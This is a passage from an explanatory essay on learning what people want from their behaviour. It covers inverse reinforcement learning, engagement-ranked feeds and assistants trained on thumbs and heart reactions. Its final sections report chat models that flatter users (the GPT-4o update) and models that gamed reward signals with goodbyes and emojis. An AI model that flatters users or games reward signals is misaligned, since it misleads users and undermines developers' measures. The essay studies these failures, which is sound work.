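P(R given the record) ∝ P(R) × P(first action given R) × P(second action given R) × …

The behavioural model gives the probabilities of the actions. A common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to sequences of actions. It makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the reward the person can expect after that action if they act well from then on. A larger β means the person makes fewer mistakes.

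*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the method's success in predicting the paths of vehicles and guiding self-driving cars in unfamiliar settings. For that purpose, the learned reward only has to produce good driving, even if it differs from the one the human driver had in mind. When the aim is to find out what someone wants, a wrong reward is a failure even if it predicts their actions well.

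### Alice's nine days

In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work or relax, and she leaves the work until the last day. They ran IRL on this record with two behavioural models. The first assumes Alice picks the best option, apart from random error. Someone like that would do the task on the first day or never, since finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. The second also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which something loses much of its value over a short delay, then loses less and less as the delay grows.

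After six days of waiting, the first model gave a very high probability to Alice not caring enough about the task for the work to be worthwhile. The second model never did. When Alice did the task, the first model's estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly what it had been before any data. That model could explain eight days of waiting followed by a day of work only if Alice chose very erratically.

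Suppose, for illustration, that the work has a value of -1, the reward has a value of 2.5 and comes a day later, and a delay of d days divides the value of anything by 1 + d.

| Alice's plan | Cost as it looks now | Reward as it looks now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1 | 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Work tomorrow | −1/2 | 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Work in two days | −1/3 | 2.5 / 4 = 0.63 | 0.29 |

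Working tomorrow looks best to her, so she waits. The next morning she makes the same calculation, gets the same answer, and waits again. On the last day, working is worth 0.25 and not working is worth nothing, so she works.

For someone who values the task at 0.5, working today is worth −0.75 and working tomorrow −0.33, so they relax on all nine days. Their record is identical to Alice's for the first eight. An hourly record wouldn't distinguish the two either, unless it included something more informative than work and rest, such as Alice opening the file and closing it again.

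A wrong behavioural model can turn those days into confidence that Alice doesn't care about the task. Suppose, for illustration, that the near-optimal model implies someone who cares would relax on 30% of days and someone who doesn't would relax on 90%. Each day off then triples the odds that Alice doesn't care, so even odds become 729 to 1 after six days and 6,561 to 1 after eight. Under the discounting model, both kinds of people nearly always relax before the deadline, so the odds hardly change.

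### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal can reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the plan works will bring it below 99%. A developer who chose by accuracy would then keep the wrong model, as with the rule of braking when the brake light is on. The mistake would show up once a shortcut to the goal became available, because the wrong model predicts that the person will keep doing the boring task.

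A more detailed record might prevent this. Someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone who reads textbooks for pleasure, so a model that correctly inferred the goal should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but they note that language modelling offers a precedent against it. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence. The tree structure mattered only in uncommon cases, and a person's long-term goal may likewise affect only a few of their actions.

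The available records also have systematic gaps. Many internet services hold brief records of many people. Companies such as Google and Facebook have long histories of individuals, but mostly of what they do online. Such a history may show a student reading course notes every day but leave out the exam, the pass mark and the internship that followed.

A full record of behaviour also leaves out what the person believed. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk.

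### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that looking for the simplest explanation of everything a person does is not enough to work out what they want, even for an observer who can already predict their behaviour perfectly in every situation.

They divide an explanation into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The observer knows only the result, p(R). Suppose that Alice's R makes finishing the paper good, and that her p pursues R with a weakness for putting things off. Now reverse both. Under −R, finishing the paper is bad, and the planner −p pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel:

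−p(−R) = p(R)

According to this second explanation, Alice hates finishing papers and reliably acts against her own wishes. It predicts the same behaviour as the first on all nine days and in every other situation, so observing her in new situations wouldn't show which is right. An assistant that accepted it would try to stop her from finishing.

Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and adding two minus signs barely changes that length. Simplicity may even favour a bad explanation. One very short explanation is that Alice wants, at each moment, exactly what she does at that moment, and never makes a mistake. This needs no information beyond her behaviour, whereas an explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify how strong each bias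 is. For example, in one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that every reasonable explanation is this complicated.

They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's wants and errors, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the reversed Alice, but not to determine how much of her waiting was a mistake.

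### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Every practical behavioural model is *misspecified*, meaning that it differs from how people turn wants into actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which differences are tolerable for an IRL algorithm with unlimited data. They counted a difference as tolerable if the learned reward is guaranteed to lead to the same best behaviour as the true one.

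An algorithm that assumes perfect choice can't tolerate any misspecification, but one that assumes Boltzmann rationality can, as long as the person takes every available action sometimes and the best action most often, in every situation. The exact rate of mistakes doesn't matter. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because on eight of the nine days her most likely action is worse for her by the standard of someone who doesn't discount.

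Every standard model fails if its discount rate or its account of how actions lead to outcomes is wrong. This first analysis counted any difference in the recommended behaviour, however slight, as a failure, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the errors could be. They found that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

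Suppose someone's reward includes a bonus of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the person multiplies value by 0.99 for each step of delay, the penalty is worth 990 on entry and cancels the bonus, so nothing they do can reveal that either exists. With a multiplier of 0.98, the penalty is worth 980 on entry. Entering the room is then worth 10, which could outweigh everything else the person wants. Rewards that are indistinguishable at one discount rate can therefore lead to very different behaviour at another.

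Few people have wants like these. The theorem describes the worst case, where a single contrived reward can break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of possible rewards might remove such cases, provided the true reward stays in the set. The error in the discount rate is more realistic, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that even the correct behavioural model may not be enough. In their example, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 and the later benefit is worth 30, with the same discounting as Alice's. Before joining, a person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. Two people who want the same things and discount the future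 in the same way can still act differently. A *naive* person joins and then goes home without exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never joins.

Alice's waiting depends on the same kind of naivety. If she foresaw her own delays, she would know on day five that not working then would mean putting it off until day nine. Waiting until day nine is worth only 0.22, while working at once is worth 0.25, so she would work on day five. By the same reasoning, applied back to the start, she would work on day one, or on day two or three if she broke ties differently.

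Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this inconsistent way, their behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine what would be best under consistent discounting. This holds in nearly every environment, even with unlimited data. To help Alice act as she would if she didn't procrastinate, an assistant would need more than a record of her behaviour.

### Assume a little, learn the errors, or ask

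Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the behavioural model can ruin the inferred reward, but their proof needs a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the points that appear in the data. Under milder conditions, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the behavioural model

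where c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the reward. Improving the behavioural model then lowers the limit on the error. The main condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never turns people away from it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, better chocolate won't make them switch to vanilla. In tests on simple grid worlds and a Moon-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward, including when the team derived the bias from real people's play.

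Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to how it measures error, because a very small reward and its negative are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. Both results can be true, since one is about plausible biases and the other about guarantees. Neither helps much with Alice, because a model that predicts she will work on the first day is more than slightly wrong about her.

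When an observer knows what kind of mistake someone makes, the mistake can be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids both, whichever is larger, but an overoptimistic person heads for the larger one and so reveals which it is.

#### Learning the errors from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, instead of assuming a particular bias. They tested it on simulated agents in a grid world, including naive and sophisticated discounters, overconfident agents and short-sighted ones. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that it is close to optimal or that the observer already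 knows its reward in some of the tasks.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning with known facts about human bias.

They also give an example that is almost the reverse of Alice's. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. Hyperbolic discounting helps explain Alice's behaviour, but a model that used it to explain everything would misinterpret this student's. It might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

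Later work covers other sources of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models mistakes that come from imperfect memory, though it assumes both the person and the algorithm know how the environment works. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) presents a method that learns to infer reward directly from behaviour, even when the behaviour is far from optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assume people follow a fixed rule, whereas people often learn as they go.

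#### Asking Alice

Alice could also say that she wants to finish the paper. Suppose that 90% of people who care about a task would say so, and 30% of those who don't would say so out of politeness. Her statement triples the odds that she cares. Under the near-optimal model in the earlier illustration, this only reduces the odds against her caring from 729 to 1 to 243 to 1. Under the discounting model, which the six days off had left near even odds, it makes the odds about 3 to 1 that she cares. Adding a statement to a long record may therefore achieve little unless the designers also correct the behavioural model, and the statement counts for less as the record grows.

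What people say about themselves is also behaviour, so using it to infer what they want requires an assumption about how wants lead to words. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Still, the errors in what people say differ from those in their other behaviour, since politeness may distort what Alice says about the paper but her procrastination needn't.

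Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations, but it could still be false. They suggest giving more weight to choices people make after reflection, such as after consulting experts or trying the options, but turning this into a safe and practical algorithm is an unsolved problem. There is a similar conflict in social media feeds between what users do and what they say they want.

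### When a finer record does help

Some extra detail about behaviour, such as how long a person takes to decide, is much easier to interpret. People usually choose between two options faster when they strongly prefer one. Psychologists explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gradually accumulates noisy evidence before deciding. A running total starts at 0 and moves up or down at random, with an average drift equal to the difference in reward between the options, μ. The person chooses A if the total reaches 1 and B if it reaches −1. When the difference is large, the total usually reaches one of these values sooner.

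As *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains, this reduces exactly to the Bradley-Terry model if the observer ignores the times. With the times, the observer can use two standard formulas:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μ)), and average time = tanh(μ) / μ

If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(μ). Dividing it by the average time gives μ, the strength of the preference.

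The table below applies these formulas to differences of various sizes. The last column is derived from the statistical information each kind of data carries about μ, assuming the person fits the model exactly.

| Difference in reward | Chooses the better option | Average time | Untimed choices needed to match one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
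| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Decision times add almost nothing when preferences are weak. When preferences are strong, the person picks the better option almost every time, so the choices barely distinguish a difference of 2 from a difference of 4, but the average decision time halves from the first to the second.

Recent work turns this into methods for learning from data. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) proves that, for a simple linear version of the model, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n observations. It also notes that many existing experiments recorded time stamps without intending to study response times, so the extra data may already be available. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their order, and cites evidence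 that knowing preference strength helps models generalise.

Response times may be most useful when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A by 1, and 30% prefer answer B by 4. A wins about 62% of comparisons, but the average preference is 0.5 in favour of B. The B raters answer about three times as fast, which shows how strongly they feel. But dividing the whole group's average choice by its average time gives 0.38 in favour of A, so that method no longer works. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tries to estimate the true average preference from one choice and one response time per rater. It cites a proof that, when the developer doesn't know which rater made which choice, no method using choices alone can do this both reliably and with a reasonable amount of data.

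These gains depend on the drift-diffusion model, which has strong support in psychology but describes only the time spent deciding. A rater comparing chat answers also spends time reading, and long answers take longer to read. A reward model that treated all this time as hesitation would underestimate how strongly people feel about long answers. Applying the formulas to Alice would also be misleading, because nine days is a very slow response and would make her look almost indifferent.

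## Social media feeds: clicks against what users say they want

Most social media feeds rank posts by predicted *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies and time spent. This treats engagement as revealed preference, assuming that someone who lingered on a video wants more like it. Platforms have enormous amounts of this data, so feeds are the largest test of whether a detailed enough record of behaviour shows what people want.

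### The host who refills the chips

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that as well, then goes home wishing they'd eaten less. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model wants only to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong comes from mistaken assumptions about how users behave rather than from greed.

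Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive side and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. The reflective side gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one. From then on, the user leaves as soon as an item fails to hook the impulsive side. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes into account the time it expects to waste. Only its gains and losses count as welfare. For anyone who opens the app,

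average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones. Suppose each wanted item is worth 3 and time elsewhere is worth 1.

| Items the user wants | Chance an item hooks the impulsive side | Average session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5 | 10 |
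| 9 | 0% | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that starts in the first row can reach the same average session of nine items by offering content that stays interesting for longer or content that is harder to put down. The first change nearly doubles welfare, while the second cuts it by 40%. If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits.

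Collecting more session lengths wouldn't help. Suppose one feed has q = 0.8 and p = 0.6, and another has q = 0.6 and p = 0.8. Because p and q play symmetrical roles, both feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of 6.5 items, but welfare is 8.5 on the first feed and 1 on the second. A survey could distinguish the feeds, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, with these values, satisfaction rises with session length on the first feed but falls on the second once sessions are long enough. Surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, but the platform only needs enough answers to see the trend.

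They also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item, like a long series of tutorials when a short one would have done. In the example above, ten instalments worth 1.5 each produce a welfare of 5, while five worth 3 each produce 10. If no content is very moreish and every item is worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

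Some moreishness may be good, since content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. For example, if an item's value rose steadily from 3 to 4 as p went from 0 to 1, and the user still wanted five items on average, welfare would peak at a p of about 0.55.

### What Twitter's ranking changed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) is an audit of Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of them. For comparison, they took the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, so that the results wouldn't simply reflect whom people had chosen to follow.

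Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet was hostile to an opposing political group and how it affected their view of each side. The table shows the effect of the engagement ranking relative to the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

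| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Hostility to an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, this behavior conflicted with what users said they wanted. For tweets overall, users also said they slightly preferred the engagement ranking, so it reflected something they valued.

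In a further analysis that they hadn't planned in advance, Milli and colleagues ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political groups. (Users' ratings of the tweets improved too, but the ranking was built from those ratings, so that is no evidence in its favour.)

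When tweets were ranked by what users said they wanted, people saw fewer attacks on their own side than under the engagement ranking, but about as many on the other side. The feed was also less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two rankings.

This may partly be because the pool was small and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of the tweets in it, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Instead of breaking ties at random, the team also tried favouring tweets without hostility to an opposing group. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side, but it added a value that the users hadn't stated.

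Other researchers have made that sort of choice openly. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that ranks very frequent posters lower, shows fewer toxic posts and favours constructive dialogue. Over two months, the team compared this feed with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one. The experimental feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

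### Coins and clicks

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured both kinds of preference in Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts from the same categories, based on how much they'd want similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them any more than with low-quality ones.

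The study can't show how common this gap is. The researchers wanted to know how people explain the gap, so they excluded the four people who didn't have one, leaving 20 participants. The threshold for having a gap was also low. Anyone who reacted to a low-quality post and gave its category one coin or none counted, although the average post received only 1.25 coins.

In interviews, participants then built an ideal feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people, such as a young conservative. These feeds had less in common with an engagement ranking than random feeds did, and their top posts came from more trustworthy sources. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, which is more encouraging than the Twitter result. But the participants were choosing for someone else, and people may find it easier to recommend a balanced feed than to read one themselves.

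Four of the 20 people built feeds that resembled an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. A written request for trustworthy news might have worked better for them than picking the posts themselves.

### How long it pays to resist

One of Kim's participants liked a single conspiracy theory post and was then shown a great many more. Users who understand how a feed learns can try to avoid this by ignoring tempting posts, giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this tradeoff is worthwhile.

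Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but they're also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Their reflective side decides whether to start listening, and their impulsive side decides for how long. The service maximises listening time, and the habits of other listeners have made the singer its default choice. Let the calm music be worth r(b) to the listener and the singer r(a). Refusing the singer pays off only if the listener looks far enough ahead:

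number of recommendations ahead > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If the calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener has to care about more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth only 2, caring about slightly more than one is enough. A less patient listener gives in, and the service keeps recommending the singer.

A button that signals disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, because the listener can make their wishes clear without refusing every song by the singer. If pressing the button lowers the listener's utility by 0.5 and the singer holds their attention twice as long as the calm music, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. If the singer holds it ten times as long, the horizon falls only to 4.85, so the button helps less when the content is more absorbing. These results are purely theoretical and assume that the service already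 knows how each type of listener behaves.

### Asking for a feed in words

Several platforms now let users describe what they want to see, rather than just press a button. Since February 2026, users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, have been able to publish a post asking the algorithm for more or less of a topic. Since June, they have also been able to make such requests privately, for one, three or seven days (Сизов, 2026, *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*). Instagram extended its own controls to its main feed that month, although they don't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). By October, Meta was also asking Facebook users what they'd rather see (Bell, 2026, *Don't like your Facebook feed?*).

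Engineers at Meta describe how such a system can work in Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*. A language model turns what the user types, says or taps into a written profile of likes and dislikes. A second, smaller model scores each candidate post against the profile, and the system drops posts that clash with it. The rest are ranked by

α × match with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

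where α sets how much the user's words count.

The team first checked whether Meta's usual predictions, which it trains on behaviour, already reflected what people had asked for. They mostly didn't. The predicted chance that a user would press "show less" was 0.208 for posts that matched the user's profile and 0.199 for posts that didn't. For "show more", the figures were 0.289 and 0.212. (All four are 90th percentiles.)

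Xu and colleagues then ran a live test for several months with adults in the United States and Canada. It covered only feedback buttons, which a language model had worded to suit each post, so it didn't measure the effect of free text. Dislikes fell by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70%, and people consumed 0.16% more content in new areas of interest. Offering the buttons without changing the ranking didn't significantly reduce either dislikes or dismissals, so the benefit came from acting on the answers.

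The best evidence on typed requests comes from shopping. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built with Alibaba on the home page of a large online store. Over three months, negative feedback fell by 0.71%, the variety of product categories people clicked on rose by 1.44%, and sales rose by 1.40%. About 57% of the commands were complaints or requests to see less of something. Clicks are poor evidence of such wishes, because someone who scrolls past an item may dislike it or just not have noticed it.

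Both companies judged success by what users did on the platform, and neither included a survey in its measures. In Kleinberg's terms, they still don't know whether they are serving salad or chips, although a drop in dislikes is a better sign than a longer session would be.

*Bonsai* (2025) comes closer to asking users directly. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky wrote descriptions of the feeds they wanted and used the resulting feeds for several weeks. They could express nuanced preferences, but writing the descriptions took more effort than using an ordinary feed, and they expected the results to follow their goals faithfully. Some enjoyed the process, while others found it mentally tiring.

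Researchers are trying to make it easier for users to write what they want from a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants describe a feed in a plain text box, then try again with either an interviewing agent or written prompts about what the feed is for and how they want to feel while using it. *PILOT* (2025) compares several kinds of controls under the same ranking method, and lets users inspect and undo what the system has recorded about them. DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduced MySky in September in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. It lets anyone with a Bluesky account see how their feed works and change it.

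### The case for trusting behaviour

Most people never use such controls. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, which is why engagement remains the main target for ranking. Xu and colleagues call this a key limitation of their system, because people who give no feedback mostly get the standard feed. A platform that relied only on stated preferences would know almost nothing about most of its users.

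Statements can also express ideals that people don't act on. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that people lean towards documentaries they feel they should watch when ordering DVDs by post, but towards action films when streaming. They assume in their model that the reflective choice is what the person really wants. A defender of behavioural data can reply that the person enjoys the action films and merely likes the idea of watching documentaries. Some of Kim's participants had similar doubts about other users. One thought "people might not care" about the values in their feed, and another expected preferences to change from day to day.

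I think this defence justifies using behaviour, but it gives weaker support for relying on engagement within a session. Platforms can also see whether people come back. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at the number of users as well as the length of their sessions, since long sessions on an app that fewer people open are a warning sign. But that warning can come late. In the worked example, the user was still opening the app after welfare had fallen from 10 to 1.

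## Training chat assistants on users' ratings and reactions

Chat assistant users leave much the same kinds of evidence as people scrolling through a feed. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a heart, continue the conversation or leave, and write back when an answer is wrong. Developers can train on all of this, which, unlike paid raters' judgements, comes from the people the assistant is supposed to help. But most answers get no rating, and a user who presses thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer to their question.

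### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

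OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and so produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer second account, it explained that it trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the weights on these rewards shape the result. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

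Training changes that look harmless can combine to reward flattery. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 3 points higher on the thumbs reward. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and thumbs have 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. Another training change that adds 0.3 points to flattering answers would put it 0.1 points ahead, although neither that change nor the thumbs reward would have done so alone.

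OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users in a trial of the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because it relied on the same kind of evidence, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences between answers. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let behavioural problems block them, even when the metrics look good.

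Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may encourage more than flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with "disempowerment potential", such as a risk of leaving the user with false beliefs. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term.

### Turning up the weight on hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its accounts can't show how much the thumbs reward contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on Meta's assistant that varied only the weight on users' reactions.

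The team chose as its training signal the heart that users can add to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one, but hearts seemed to reflect more than a passing mood. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. The team trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

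They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live trial, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, while safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The answers became more positive and "bubbly". When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model repeatedly ended its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

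People often add a heart when they end a conversation warmly. A goodbye in the records therefore makes a heart more likely, and the model trained to earn hearts learned to say goodbye. The 0.95 correlation didn't reveal this problem because it came from ten versions that hadn't been trained to earn hearts. After its own failure, OpenAI planned to rely more on long-term satisfaction, but training could exploit hearts even though they were linked to whether people came back.

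### What a thumbs-up measures

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with for fun and company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and found four ways such signals mislead.

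- Users often don't rate a clarifying question, but they do rate the concrete answer that follows. A model of thumbs therefore prefers a long answer now to a question that would have led to a better one.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies by type of chat, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the type.
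- The models rely too much on the mood of earlier messages, which the latest answer didn't create.

The third problem is easy to miss in a test of accuracy. Suppose half of all ratings come from a type of chat where 90% are positive, and half from a type where 50% are. A model that looks only at the type will predict 70% of ratings correctly without reading any answers. But it will give every possible reply to a message the same score, so it can't help the assistant choose between them.

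Version 12 was the team's clearest failure. The reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, whereas the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, it was only 43.7% for version 12. In a week-long trial, the share of days on which people used the characters hardly changed (+0.05%), and use among active users fell by 2.9%. The answers also contained far more emojis than usual. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the model to produce answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They don't single out the thumbs data as the cause. But scores from the models that predict thumbs-up and continued conversation had trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they wouldn't have revealed the failure.

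The team then set a limit. If the reward model prefers a new version more than 65% of the time, they treat this as a sign of overfitting. They also decided against using predicted reactions as a direct reward. Instead, the predictions for thumbs-up and continued conversation help to rank several candidate answers to each prompt, and the best answers go into the data for fine-tuning. This puts less pressure on a flawed signal, because it can only choose among answers that existing models already write. Later versions did better. Version 14 raised the share of days with use by 8.8% and the amount of use by 11.2%. (Those are measures of engagement, with all the limits they have for feeds.)

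Hiding a cue from the reward model may not be enough to stop the cue from spreading. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji before the reward model scored an answer, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the rise to the assistant copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, which still contained emojis.

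### When training increases agreement

Suppose a user writes that they think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Some of a model's possible answers agree and others correct the mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward model makes agreement more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training.)

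They start from the formula given earlier for the best possible policy, which multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(score/β). A larger β means gentler training. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(score/β) among those answers, m₀ the average among the corrections, and Z the average among all answers. Then

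change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

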